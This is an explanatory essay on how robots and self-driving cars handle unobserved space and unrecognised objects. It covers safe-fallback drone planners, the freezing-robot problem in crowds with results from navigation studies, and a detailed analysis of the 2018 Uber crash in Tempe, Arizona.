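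For the laundry robot, the exception would rely on the assumption that nobody is touching the robot when it starts. This is a much weaker assumption than that the hallway is empty, but it would be false if a toddler were leaning on the robot. The sphere is centred on the robot's current position, so a robot that makes many short moves could in principle also creep backwards into space it never saw. The software could prevent this by clearing a fixed zone once, at start-up.

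The drone's global planner may also be optimistic and draw a path through unseen rooms, as long as a pessimistic local planner controls the next few metres and always ends its plan with a stop in space the drone has seen. The drone can then head for a distant goal without first mapping everything on the way.

### A fast plan with a safe fallback

A planner that ends every plan with a stop has to start slowing down early, even if the next camera image would show that the way is clear. FASTER, the planner by Tordesillas and colleagues, avoids much of this by computing two paths in every round:

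1. It plans a fast path towards the goal, treating unobserved space as free.
2. It finds the point where this path first enters unobserved space.
3. It goes back along the path to the last point from which the drone can still stop in time, using the braking distance v²/(2a).
4. From there it plans a second path, the fallback, which stays in space the drone has seen to be free and ends in a stop.

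The drone flies the first part of the fast path while computing a new fast path and fallback. If the new calculation fails or takes too long, the drone continues on the old path and then follows its fallback. It brakes only when no new plan arrives in time, whereas a purely pessimistic planner builds braking into the path the drone flies.

In the hidden-obstacle test, FASTER completed all five runs at each of the three speed limits. The fallback made no difference at 4 metres per second and prevented every crash at 8. In another corner test, the drone flew the next stretch at 6.02 metres per second, compared with 5.06 for a planner restricted to observed free space.

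The team also ran FASTER in ten simulated forests, where it reached all ten goals and flew an average of 77.6 metres. A planner that treated unseen space as occupied reached nine goals and averaged 155.8 metres. Another that treated it as free also reached nine and averaged 105.3 metres. The planners differ in other ways, so not all of the difference in results comes from how they treat unseen space. Real drones running FASTER reached 7.8 metres per second, and a wheeled robot reached its top speed of about 2 metres per second.

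Tordesillas and colleagues prove that the drone's path always stays in free space, but the proof assumes an error-free map and a world where nothing else moves. A fallback path that ends in an empty patch of hallway is no longer safe if a child runs into it.

### Turning the sensor towards the unknown

A fallback keeps the robot safe but gives it no new information, so a robot that never looks at the space blocking its path can keep returning to the fallback. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *FLAP* with their own version of FASTER. They placed a simulated drone with a forward-facing camera below an overhead obstacle and set a goal above it. The fast path kept leading straight up into space the camera could not see, so the drone kept repeating a fallback that barely moved it. It never got out from under the obstacle, although other planners found a safe way around.

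FLAP plans where the drone looks as well as where it flies. It keeps two distance maps, one that treats only detected obstacles as unsafe and one that also treats unobserved space as unsafe. Where the path crosses from observed into unobserved space, FLAP adds a stretch before the crossing during which the drone must bring the space ahead into view. The planner also chooses when this stretch begins, because a drone that waits until the boundary to look has to brake there. The strength of the viewing requirement depends on speed, so the drone can stay fast if it can keep the space in view and otherwise slows down.

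In a simulated winding corridor, FLAP took 40.2 seconds, while a pessimistic planner that flew from one safe viewpoint to the next took 74.5 seconds. Both flew about 73 metres, so the pessimistic planner took longer because it slowed down and stopped. The FLAP team also tested its own version of FASTER, which replanned 563 times, against 182 for FLAP. At one point this version's fast path led left and its fallback led right, and it followed the fallback almost continuously. The original FASTER might have done better.

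Looking at unseen space can take extra movement, and a sensor with a very narrow view makes it harder. On a real drone whose laser scanner could see only 7 degrees below the horizontal, FLAP had to back away from the landing area several times during the descent to keep it in view. In a simulation with a scanner that saw little outside a flat plane, FLAP finished only six of ten runs.

Banfi and colleagues tested a similar idea on a wheeled robot, which is closer to a household machine. Their planner finds two possible routes, sends the robot to a spot where its camera can tell them apart, and then picks one. In simulations with a noisy camera where one route was a dead end, the robot drove 12.4 metres on average. With the 3.5-metre-range planner it drove 15.5 metres, because it went almost to the end before turning back. From starting points with a mostly clear run to the goal, looking first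 made the trip about 10 percent longer.

In ten runs per planner on a real robot, the short-range planner reached the goal eight times and the planner that looked first reached it seven times, but the planner that looked first drove 11.4 metres on average instead of 13.5. Looking first is worthwhile when the robot has a real choice of routes, as the laundry robot does if it can go through the kitchen instead of squeezing past the heap.

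### What Nav2 does by default

Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for robots that run ROS (the Robot Operating System), uses a grid map called a costmap. ROS Wiki's *costmap 2d*, which documents the version for the older ROS 1, explains that the underlying cells have only three states: free, occupied and unknown. These states don't preserve Elfes's probabilities, so a cell at 0.58 has to become one of the three.

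Nav2's *Costmap 2D* treats unobserved space as free by default, because its *track_unknown_space* setting defaults to "false". The example configuration in the documentation adds obstacles to the map only if they are within 2.5 metres. With the default setting, anything further away that is not on a stored map counts as free space until the robot gets closer.

The path planner has its own setting, *allow_unknown*. An example in *Smac 2D 플래너*, a Korean page about one of Nav2's planners, sets it to "true", which lets the robot travel through unknown space. A reply to a forum question by So Young (2021) quotes the same value as the default for a ROS 1 planner. Someone who wants a default-deny robot has to change both this setting and the costmap's, because if the costmap has already turned unobserved cells into free ones, the planner will treat them as free even when it is set to avoid unknown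 space.

The defaults are reasonable for a slow robot in a mapped building if its sensor range exceeds its braking distance. They are riskier for a robot with a narrow camera that often turns or reverses into space the camera has not covered.

Nav2 also has a procedure for robots that get stuck. Its *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes a default program that computes a new path once a second and starts recovery actions when navigation fails. The four actions are clearing both costmaps (one covers the area around the robot and the other the whole route), spinning, waiting, and backing up. A version published by the Dutch network operator Alliander spins the robot by 90 degrees, waits 5 seconds and reverses 30 centimetres.

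Clearing the map is a good remedy for false obstacles. A person who has walked away may leave occupied cells behind, and the robot could wait in front of them indefinitely. After clearing, the heap would reappear with the next scan because the robot is facing it. A low toy that the sensor detected from further back might not reappear, and under the default settings its cells would count as free.

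For a default-deny robot, the effect of clearing cells depends on what they become. If they become free, the recovery turns default-deny into default-permit just when the robot has found no permitted path. If they become unobserved, the robot loses its record of the floor it had confirmed as clear, and its rule again treats its own position as an obstacle. Spinning then helps because it lets the sensors observe the surroundings again, but reversing helps only if the robot can see behind itself.

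A strict robot would also reach this point more often, because it rejects more paths. A better recovery would delete only old obstacle readings, keep recent readings of free floor, and make the robot look before it moves.

### When doing nothing is always slightly cheaper

A robot can also stay put when its map shows a free path, as in the "do nothing" loop from *The Irrational Machine*. The paper illustrates the loop with a small grid on which two first steps towards the goal are almost equally good. Starting to move adds a small penalty, for instance because an energy manager discourages acceleration from rest, and this is enough to make waiting score better than either step.

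The error is in judging movement one step at a time. Suppose, for example, that the robot gains 0.25 points for each step forward and loses 0.30 points when it starts moving. Taking one step would lose 0.05 points overall and waiting would lose nothing, so the robot waits. But a trip of 20 steps would gain 5 points and lose the 0.30 only once, so a planner that compared whole trips would leave immediately.

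Unobserved space makes this trap more likely if the planner slightly penalizes entering it instead of forbidding it, because the penalty falls on the first steps and most of the benefit comes later. Another cause listed in *The Irrational Machine* is a map that flickers between two interpretations. A cell that hovers around a threshold, like the one at the edge of the heap, can open and close a path from one round to the next.

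The paper considers a robot paralyzed if it has gone through many rounds of planning within a set period without moving or making progress. The proposed remedies include committing to a chosen step for a short time and switching plans only if the new one is better by a clear margin. Near people, a robot has to drop this commitment as soon as its sensors detect something new in its path.

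## Robots that freeze in crowds

An occupancy grid records where things are now. People move, so a robot crossing a busy room also has to predict where they will be when it reaches them. Those predictions can stop the robot even when it has detected everyone in the room and recognized each of them as a person.

### How every path closes

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, gave the freezing-robot problem its name. Trautman later set out the full argument in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech):

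1. The software predicts each person's path separately, as if nobody reacted to the robot.
2. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes.
3. The planner keeps the robot out of every place where a person is reasonably likely to be, so the forbidden region around each person grows.
4. The regions merge, and no path remains.

The second step is a feature of ordinary tracking software. One standard method, the Kalman filter, projects a person's position forward at their current speed and adds an allowance for random changes of pace or direction. Each new measurement shrinks the allowance, but there are no measurements of the future, so the allowance grows with every step of the forecast.

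Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hall is 8 metres wide and the robot's centre must stay at least 0.5 metres to either side of a person's centre. The standard deviation of each person's predicted position grows by 0.3 metres every second. A cautious planner might keep the robot that far from every position within two standard deviations of the prediction, a range with about a 95 percent chance of containing the person. At t seconds ahead, the planner would then block off a band 2 × (0.5 + 2 × 0.3t) metres wide, or 1 + 1.2t, for each person.

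| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Forbidden band per person | People needed to close the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 1.0 m | 8 |
| 1 | 0.3 m | 2.2 m | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 3.4 m | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 4.6 m | 2 |

At 3 seconds ahead, two people block the hall if they are well spread out, for instance if each is 2 metres from a different wall. If both are near the same wall, the other side stays open. At just under 6 seconds ahead, one person in the middle is enough to block it.

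A robot that replans as it moves does not need to give the 3-second forecast as much weight, because it will have new sensor readings by then. Trautman describes a method by Du Toit and Burdick that uses this fact to hold the uncertainty at the level of the sensor error. If that error is 0.1 metres, each band stays 1.4 metres wide, and it takes six people instead of two to block the hall.

### Would perfect prediction help?

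Most researchers who tackled freezing before Trautman's thesis tried to improve the prediction of each person or limit its uncertainty. Trautman argues that even perfect individual prediction would fail in a dense enough crowd. A planner gives every possible robot path a cost, which rises with its length and with any collisions. Normally it has to average this cost over all the things people might do. With perfect prediction there is only one future to consider, and the cost is

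J = c(robot's path, person 1's path, …, person n's path).

In this expression, people's paths are fixed whatever the robot does. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so the robot's best path can only get worse, and in a room of fixed size there is eventually no way through. Adding uncertainty makes the problem worse by spreading each person over more of the floor. Trautman concludes that the expression leaves out the way people make room for one another. When two people walk towards you shoulder to shoulder, the gap between them may be too narrow to pass through, but they will usually widen it.

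The argument is sound for a packed room. Once eight evenly spaced people stand across the hall, the hall is blocked whether the forecast is poor (bottom row of the table) or perfect (top row). That is about one person per square metre, the density of a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd in Trautman's experiments.

With between two and seven people in the hall, though, a robot that could get through with a perfect forecast may freeze with a poor one. Trautman accepts that better prediction works below some density. The thesis's statement that individual prediction and its uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing is therefore too strong for most halls most of the time.

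"Perfect individual prediction" here means knowing only where each person will walk if the robot has no influence on them. Software that could predict how everyone would respond to each move the robot might make could also predict the gap, without a separate theory of cooperation.

In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) took recordings of real pedestrians, removed one person, and had a planner plot a route from that person's starting point to their destination. At least one path must exist, because the missing person walked it, and a planner with perfect knowledge of everyone else's movements could in principle find it. But the path may exist only because the others made room for the missing person.

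Better forecasts have also disappointed in practice. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a state-of-the-art prediction model on a self-balancing robot and had people walk around it in a laboratory. The model's predictions remained accurate, but the robot was no safer or faster than when it assumed that everyone would keep walking at the same speed.

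### Two boxes in an empty hall

If the two people in the hall are replaced by two unrecognized boxes, each half a metre wide with its centre 2 metres from the wall, a default-deny robot treats the boxes as people. If it also predicts their movements as it would a person's, each box gets a band 4.6 metres wide at 3 seconds, and the bands block the hall even though nobody is in it.

This is freezing in the strict sense, because the robot could pass safely even if both boxes were people. If the robot is also half a metre wide and drives down the middle, it has 1.5 metres free on each side. The separation formula from the home corridor allows it to pass a possible person at that distance at about 1 metre per second. The 3-second forecast treats the hall as blocked because, unlike the formula, it includes places someone could walk to long after the robot would have stopped.

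Waiting works less well here than in a crowd because the boxes, like the heap in the hallway, won't move out of the way as people eventually do.

### A forecast in which people make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is a prediction method called *interacting Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over all the paths a person might take. Given someone's movements so far and perhaps a likely destination, it makes smooth paths that fit both more probable than erratic ones. The method starts with a separate Gaussian process for each person and one for the robot, and then links them:

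p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

Here r is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the people's paths, z stands for the observations so far, and Z scales the total probability to one. Without ψ, this would be the independent prediction that leads to freezing. The interaction term ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two of the walkers come too close. For each pair at each future moment, it multiplies the probability by

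1 − α × exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the term counts. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, say, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers would be in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre, 0.87 at 1 metre and almost 1 at 2 metres. Three successive moments at half a metre multiply to about 0.06.

A combination in which the robot walks straight into a couple therefore scores badly. One in which the couple part slightly and the robot also shifts may score much better, even though each person's path is a little less likely than walking straight on. The software looks for the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination. Then the sensors take new measurements and the calculation starts again.

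Trautman considered a simpler model in which people react to whatever path the robot picks. He rejected it in his thesis because the robot would in effect assume that it controls the crowd, which would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot is another pedestrian and also has to give way.

The calculation requires a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that sampling-based planners need on the order of 2^(2nT) samples to cover the possible actions of n people over T time steps. For five people and ten steps, that is about 10³⁰ samples, so practical planners can search only a small part of the possibilities and may miss the cooperative solution.

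### Lunchtime in the cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria over about three months. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while between five and thirty people got their lunch. Nobody told them how to behave, though signs on the doors mentioned a robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the planner received data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

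People hardly noticed the first version of the robot in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, and people who haven't seen a robot can't cooperate with it. The researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

The team completed 488 runs with five ways of steering:

- A noncooperative planner predicted each person separately.
- Basic interacting Gaussian processes assumed one known destination per person.
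- A multiple-goal version allowed for several destinations, such as pizza and then a drink, and for uncertain arrival times.
- A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres per second, and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked likely.
- A human operator steered by remote control.

An operator pressed the emergency stop if the robot came within 1 metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The paper counts those runs as unsafe, so the figures below are for interventions, not injuries.

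| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 28% |
| Multiple-goal version | 108 | 19% |

The noncooperative planner often found no safe way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough. This counts as freezing even though the robot kept moving. The reactive planner was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out. The multiple-goal planner took about as long as the human operators at most densities.

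The gap between 63 and 19 percent is partly because the noncooperative planner met denser crowds. Applying the multiple-goal planner's rate at each density, which the paper reports, to the crowds that the noncooperative planner faced gives about 32 percent unsafe runs. At equal density, then, the multiple-goal planner's runs were unsafe roughly half as often, rather than a third as often. That is still a large advantage, but it disappeared in the two densest groups of runs, where all five runs with the multiple-goal planner and 15 of 16 with the noncooperative one were unsafe. The researchers say that above 0.8 people per square metre even human operators found it extremely hard to steer.

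Other features of the experiment could have helped the robot. An operator always stayed within a few metres of it, which probably influenced the crowd. With the cooperative planners, the robot also kept turning on the spot when its way was blocked, so people could see that it was looking for a way through. One diner noticed this and kept stepping in front of it as it turned, which the researchers called the "robot dance". When the robot stopped under the reactive planner, it was hard to tell whether it was waiting or switched off.

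### Ways to avoid freezing since then

Later researchers have tried to get similar results with less computation or without relying on people's help. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) used reinforcement learning in simulation, where software learns by trial and error which movements earn a reward. The learned policy accounts for coordination between the robot and people without an explicit formula for it.

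Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, instead tried to keep the robot away from places where it would freeze. In their geometric definition of the problem, Ω is the smallest distance the planner must keep from anyone. If the people in front of the robot are all within Ω of it, and neighbours are less than 2Ω apart, the planner will reject every way forward. With Ω at half a metre, a row of people just under a metre apart is enough to stop the robot, and the row of eight in the hall almost fits that description.

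Frozone predicts where nearby people will be a short time later and identifies those whose movements could trap the robot. It draws a boundary around their predicted positions and turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the area inside, passing behind people where it can. The paper reports over 80 percent less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios. The method is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre and does not assume that anyone cooperates. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely without people's help.

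Trautman and Patel's replay test shows how easily an attempt to stop a robot from being too cautious can make it pass too close to people, or the reverse. They trained a well-known learned planner, SARL, in several simulated settings. After training in a crowded corridor, it took paths up to 23.8 times as long as the human's. After training in a sparser corridor, it came within 21 centimetres of someone in 21 percent of runs, closer than any two people had passed in the recordings. A newer version of interacting Gaussian processes came that close in 5 percent of the 10-metre runs and rarely took long detours.

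### Recent tests that measure freezing

In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows people who are already going its way. The software groups pedestrians by position, speed and direction, and a learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow. A second program plans the next few steps towards that point and keeps the robot away from people. The approach makes sense in a stream of commuters, but it doesn't help in a hall with two boxes and nobody to follow.

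Their tests are more useful here for what happened to the older planners. In one setting, simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot. In the other, they replayed recorded paths and walked on regardless. One of the planners, ORCA, relies on an assumption that *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds, describes as each side taking half of the responsibility for avoiding the other. The results for the recorded street scenes were:

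| Planner | Time at a standstill, people react | Time at a standstill, people don't react | Runs with a collision, people react | Runs with a collision, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 1.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 26% |
| Short-range planner without crowd-following | 1.0% | 5.6% | 0% | 9% |
| SARL | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0% | 71% |
| CrowdAttn, another learned planner | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 44% |
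| HiCrowd | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 12% |

No planner collided with anyone while people made room. When people stopped making room, ORCA and the short-range planner froze more and also collided. The two older learned planners froze less but collided far more often. A collision ended the run, so these robots also had less time to freeze. Even HiCrowd collided in about one run in eight, counting anything closer than half a metre as a collision.

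Time spent standing still is a poor measure of freezing because it leaves out movement without progress. Among people who reacted to the robot, ORCA was stationary only 1.3 percent of the time but failed to reach the goal in time in 23 percent of runs. Its paths averaged about 40 metres, compared with 19 for HiCrowd, and much of the extra distance was movement without progress.

HiCrowd also made 20 trips through a crowded science museum, often with around ten people nearby, and the team saw no collisions or freezing. However, the robot drove itself only while a human supervisor held its handle, and the researchers say the trials would not have been permitted otherwise. Visitors were making room for a person walking with a robot, and they may do so less readily for a robot alone.

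Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated much denser crowds, with 11 to 21 people in a square 3 metres across. That is 1.2 to 2.3 people per square metre, and the upper figure is more than twice the cafeteria's maximum. They penalized their learned planner for bringing the robot too close to people, but reduced the penalty as more people crowded around the robot, so that it would keep moving toward its goal. The robot was nearly stationary less than 1 percent of the time.

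With 21 people, the new planner reached its goal without a collision in 86 percent of runs. ORCA did so in 75 percent and froze more often, even though it received everyone's exact position and speed. Counting runs with collisions, the new planner reached its goal over 98 percent of the time, so in roughly one run in eight it hit somebody on the way. The paper calls this "unsafe success". In a home or a hospital it would be an accident, and it would have been better for the robot to freeze.

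Some benchmarks now prevent planners from improving their scores by forcing people aside. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulator in which 20 people avoid each other but do not react to the robot. This is a reasonable test of whether a robot depends on cooperation, but a weak test of freezing, because the crowd, at 20 people in 144 square metres, is far sparser than a cafeteria at lunchtime.

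### Who has to make room

A robot that counts on people to step aside will drive closer to them than one that doesn't, and anyone who fails to step aside bears the risk. Someone with a walking frame may need several seconds to move half a metre. A wheelchair user with people on both sides may have nowhere to go, and a toddler may not understand that they need to move. Results averaged over a crowd don't show these cases. The cafeteria study reports how many runs were unsafe, but not whether the people in the way could have moved.

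Trautman's thesis gives a partial reply. The robot initially expects a person to make room, but it weighs that expectation against what it observes. If the person keeps coming or stays where they are, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation and the robot goes around. The thesis reports that this happened in the cafeteria.

This works if the robot gets the evidence while it can still stop or turn, which may not be clear from a simulation. Trautman and Patel found that one version of their method had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 percent of runs against recorded pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people giving way too easily.

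A second reply is that ignoring cooperation was more dangerous, since the noncooperative robot needed more emergency stops. That is true of a robot that has to keep moving, but the reactive robot needed no emergency stops because it waited. A delivery robot could also wait, and cross the cafeteria at two o'clock. The case for relying on people to cooperate is strongest where waiting would do harm, such as when the robot is blocking a corridor.

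People also cooperate less than the theory suggests. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, two at a time, build towers of blocks at small tables while a robot drove between them. They ran the study in Michigan and Toulouse with two different robots, and compared four ways of predicting people's movement with no prediction. Participants often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the cooperative prediction model did no better than simple ones. When the robot moved more efficiently, people were often less efficient and less comfortable.

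The workspace was cramped and held two busy people, while the cafeteria held a moving crowd, so the results do not contradict each other. Someone trying to finish a tower has less reason to step aside than someone walking to get food. A robot's appearance matters too. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites an experiment with a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot, in which the robot's size and movement changed how people moved around it. It also describes stand-offs in which self-driving cars get stuck because it is unclear who will yield.

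A robot can reduce the burden on people by doing more than its half of the work of avoiding a collision. *Look Further* describes a planner by Geldenbott and Leung that encourages the robot to make its larger movements early, so that it has already moved aside by the time someone reaches it.

A stricter safeguard is to let predicted cooperation influence the robot's route but never its stopping distance. The robot may head for a gap that it expects to open, as long as it can stop if the gap stays closed. This protects the person with the walking frame, but it brings back some of the freezing. In a crowd of one person per square metre, a robot has at best about half a metre of free space around it, and at that distance the corridor formula allows 0.15 metres per second. To pass between two people, it would have to get closer than the formula permits at any speed, so it would have to wait until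 they moved, which seems the right outcome if they can't.

### Things that cannot make room

To make room for a robot, someone has to notice it, work out where it is going and be able to move. A box can do none of these. A sleeping dog has not noticed the robot, and if the motor wakes it, the dog may run in any direction, including under the wheels.

A robot that treats both a person and a box as people will make a new mistake if it uses a joint model. Trautman and Patel use the spread of a person's predicted paths to measure their flexibility, or willingness to compromise. If the software gives a box the same spread as a person, the robot will expect the box to step aside. The uncertainty that made the hall look blocked under independent prediction now makes the robot too optimistic about getting through.

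Suppose a box in a doorway leaves a 40-centimetre gap for a robot that is 50 centimetres wide. The joint model treats the box as a person and may assign a fairly high probability to it moving aside, so the robot drives up to the doorway. The box stays where it is, and the robot eventually turns back, having wasted a minute. If the obstacle were a sleeping dog, the robot would also have driven right up to the animal.

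Engineers should therefore separate the two instructions in "treat it as a person." To protect an unrecognized object, the robot should keep the same distance and speed as it would beside a person, but it should not predict that the object will cooperate as a person might.

The software can also take into account how long something has stayed still. If the boxes in the hall have not moved for several minutes, it might let the uncertainty in their positions grow by 0.05 metres per second instead of 0.3. At 3 seconds, each forbidden band would then be 1.6 metres wide instead of 4.6, and the two boxes would leave almost 5 metres of the hall open. But a dog that has slept in the same spot for an hour can be on its feet in a second, so the robot can plan a route past something because it is still, but shouldn't speed up beside it for that reason.

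## The 2018 Tempe crash, where unknown objects were treated as stationary

A robot that expects every object to move may find no way through an empty hall. Uber's experimental self-driving car, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, did the opposite and treated objects it could not identify as stationary. On the night of 18 March 2018, it killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

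The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. The pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, also contributed. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never braked hard.

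### The class called "other"

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). It then predicted each object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class. It assumed they were standing still and didn't treat them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This is a default-permit rule, because the car could pass an unidentified object at full speed as long as nothing marked it as a hazard. The NTSB explains that the direction of an unknown object would also have been unknown. That is a good reason not to predict a particular direction, but it doesn't justify assuming the object will stay still.

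Two other design choices made the rule more dangerous. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It also assigned no goal to jaywalking pedestrians. It could predict from their measured speed that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber expected jaywalkers and trained its operators to deal with them.

### From first detection to impact

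The software's records show these classifications and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
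| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected her first and estimated her speed. The later classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When the lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed.

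Judging from the lane widths and positions in the NTSB report, she walked about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second, which is the walking speed that the factory standards assume. Software that kept her earlier positions could have measured this speed long before the crash, but Uber's software discarded them each time it reclassified her. Even when it had some history, 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

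A more cautious rule for "other" objects would therefore not have been enough. A car that braked whenever the label was "other" would have started braking 5.2 seconds before impact and stopped at 4.2 seconds, when the label changed to "vehicle". An object that keeps switching between classes is unrecognized whatever its latest label is, so the car has to stay cautious even after the label changes.

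The software did not detect that the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. It treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

### One second without emergency braking

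The software now classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared or a *jerk* of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit controls how quickly the brakes can build up force.

An emergency triggered *action suppression*, a one-second hold on braking. During that second, the software would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The car did not alert her when the hold began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it had added the hold because it worried that false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

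If the hazard was still there after the hold, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

An emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the limits allowed. After another second the car would be closer, and an obstacle still in its path would require even harder braking. The software could therefore brake hard after the hold only if the obstacle had moved or the first assessment had been wrong. Otherwise, the hold ended with the alert.

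In Tempe, the operator looked up about a second before the crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

False alarms were a reasonable concern, since hard braking on a 45 mph road is dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a short hold might make technical sense in a system still under development, but it found that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous. Uber's design left one operator to handle the whole emergency, because the company had cut the number in each car from two about five months before the crash.

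Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

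The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are probably optimistic. In tests by Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, another Volvo model with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, slower than the Tempe car was going. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash at the correct speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The standard system would therefore probably have made the Tempe impact much gentler, but it is less certain that it would have prevented it.

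### When braking could still have stopped the car

The counterfactual figures below are based on the speeds and distances in the NTSB report, but the NTSB did not calculate them. To stop within distance d, a car at speed v needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d).

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
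| 2.6 | 49 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 8.5 m/s² |

When the software first labelled her "other", 5.2 seconds before impact, braking as gently as a driver does for a red light would have stopped the car in time. At 1.2 seconds, even braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, would not have stopped it in time. The police found that the SUV could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, but that would have been enough only if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

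Brakes take time to build up force, so the car had to start braking earlier than it appears from the table. Under Uber's jerk limit, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration, which was longer than it had left when the software recognized the emergency. From 45 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's jerk and deceleration limits. The latest it could start braking was about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

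So removing the one-second hold would not have been enough by itself to prevent the crash. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds under the same jerk limit, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. That could have greatly improved her chances of survival, but the car could have stopped in time only if it had started slowing down earlier.

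### What stopping for every unknown object would have cost

A rule that made the car stop gently at 5.2 seconds before impact would also have applied to everything else the software labelled "other". The stop looks obvious in hindsight because we know the object was a person. The NTSB report does not include the rate of false alarms, so we can't use it to calculate how many unnecessary stops the rule would have caused.

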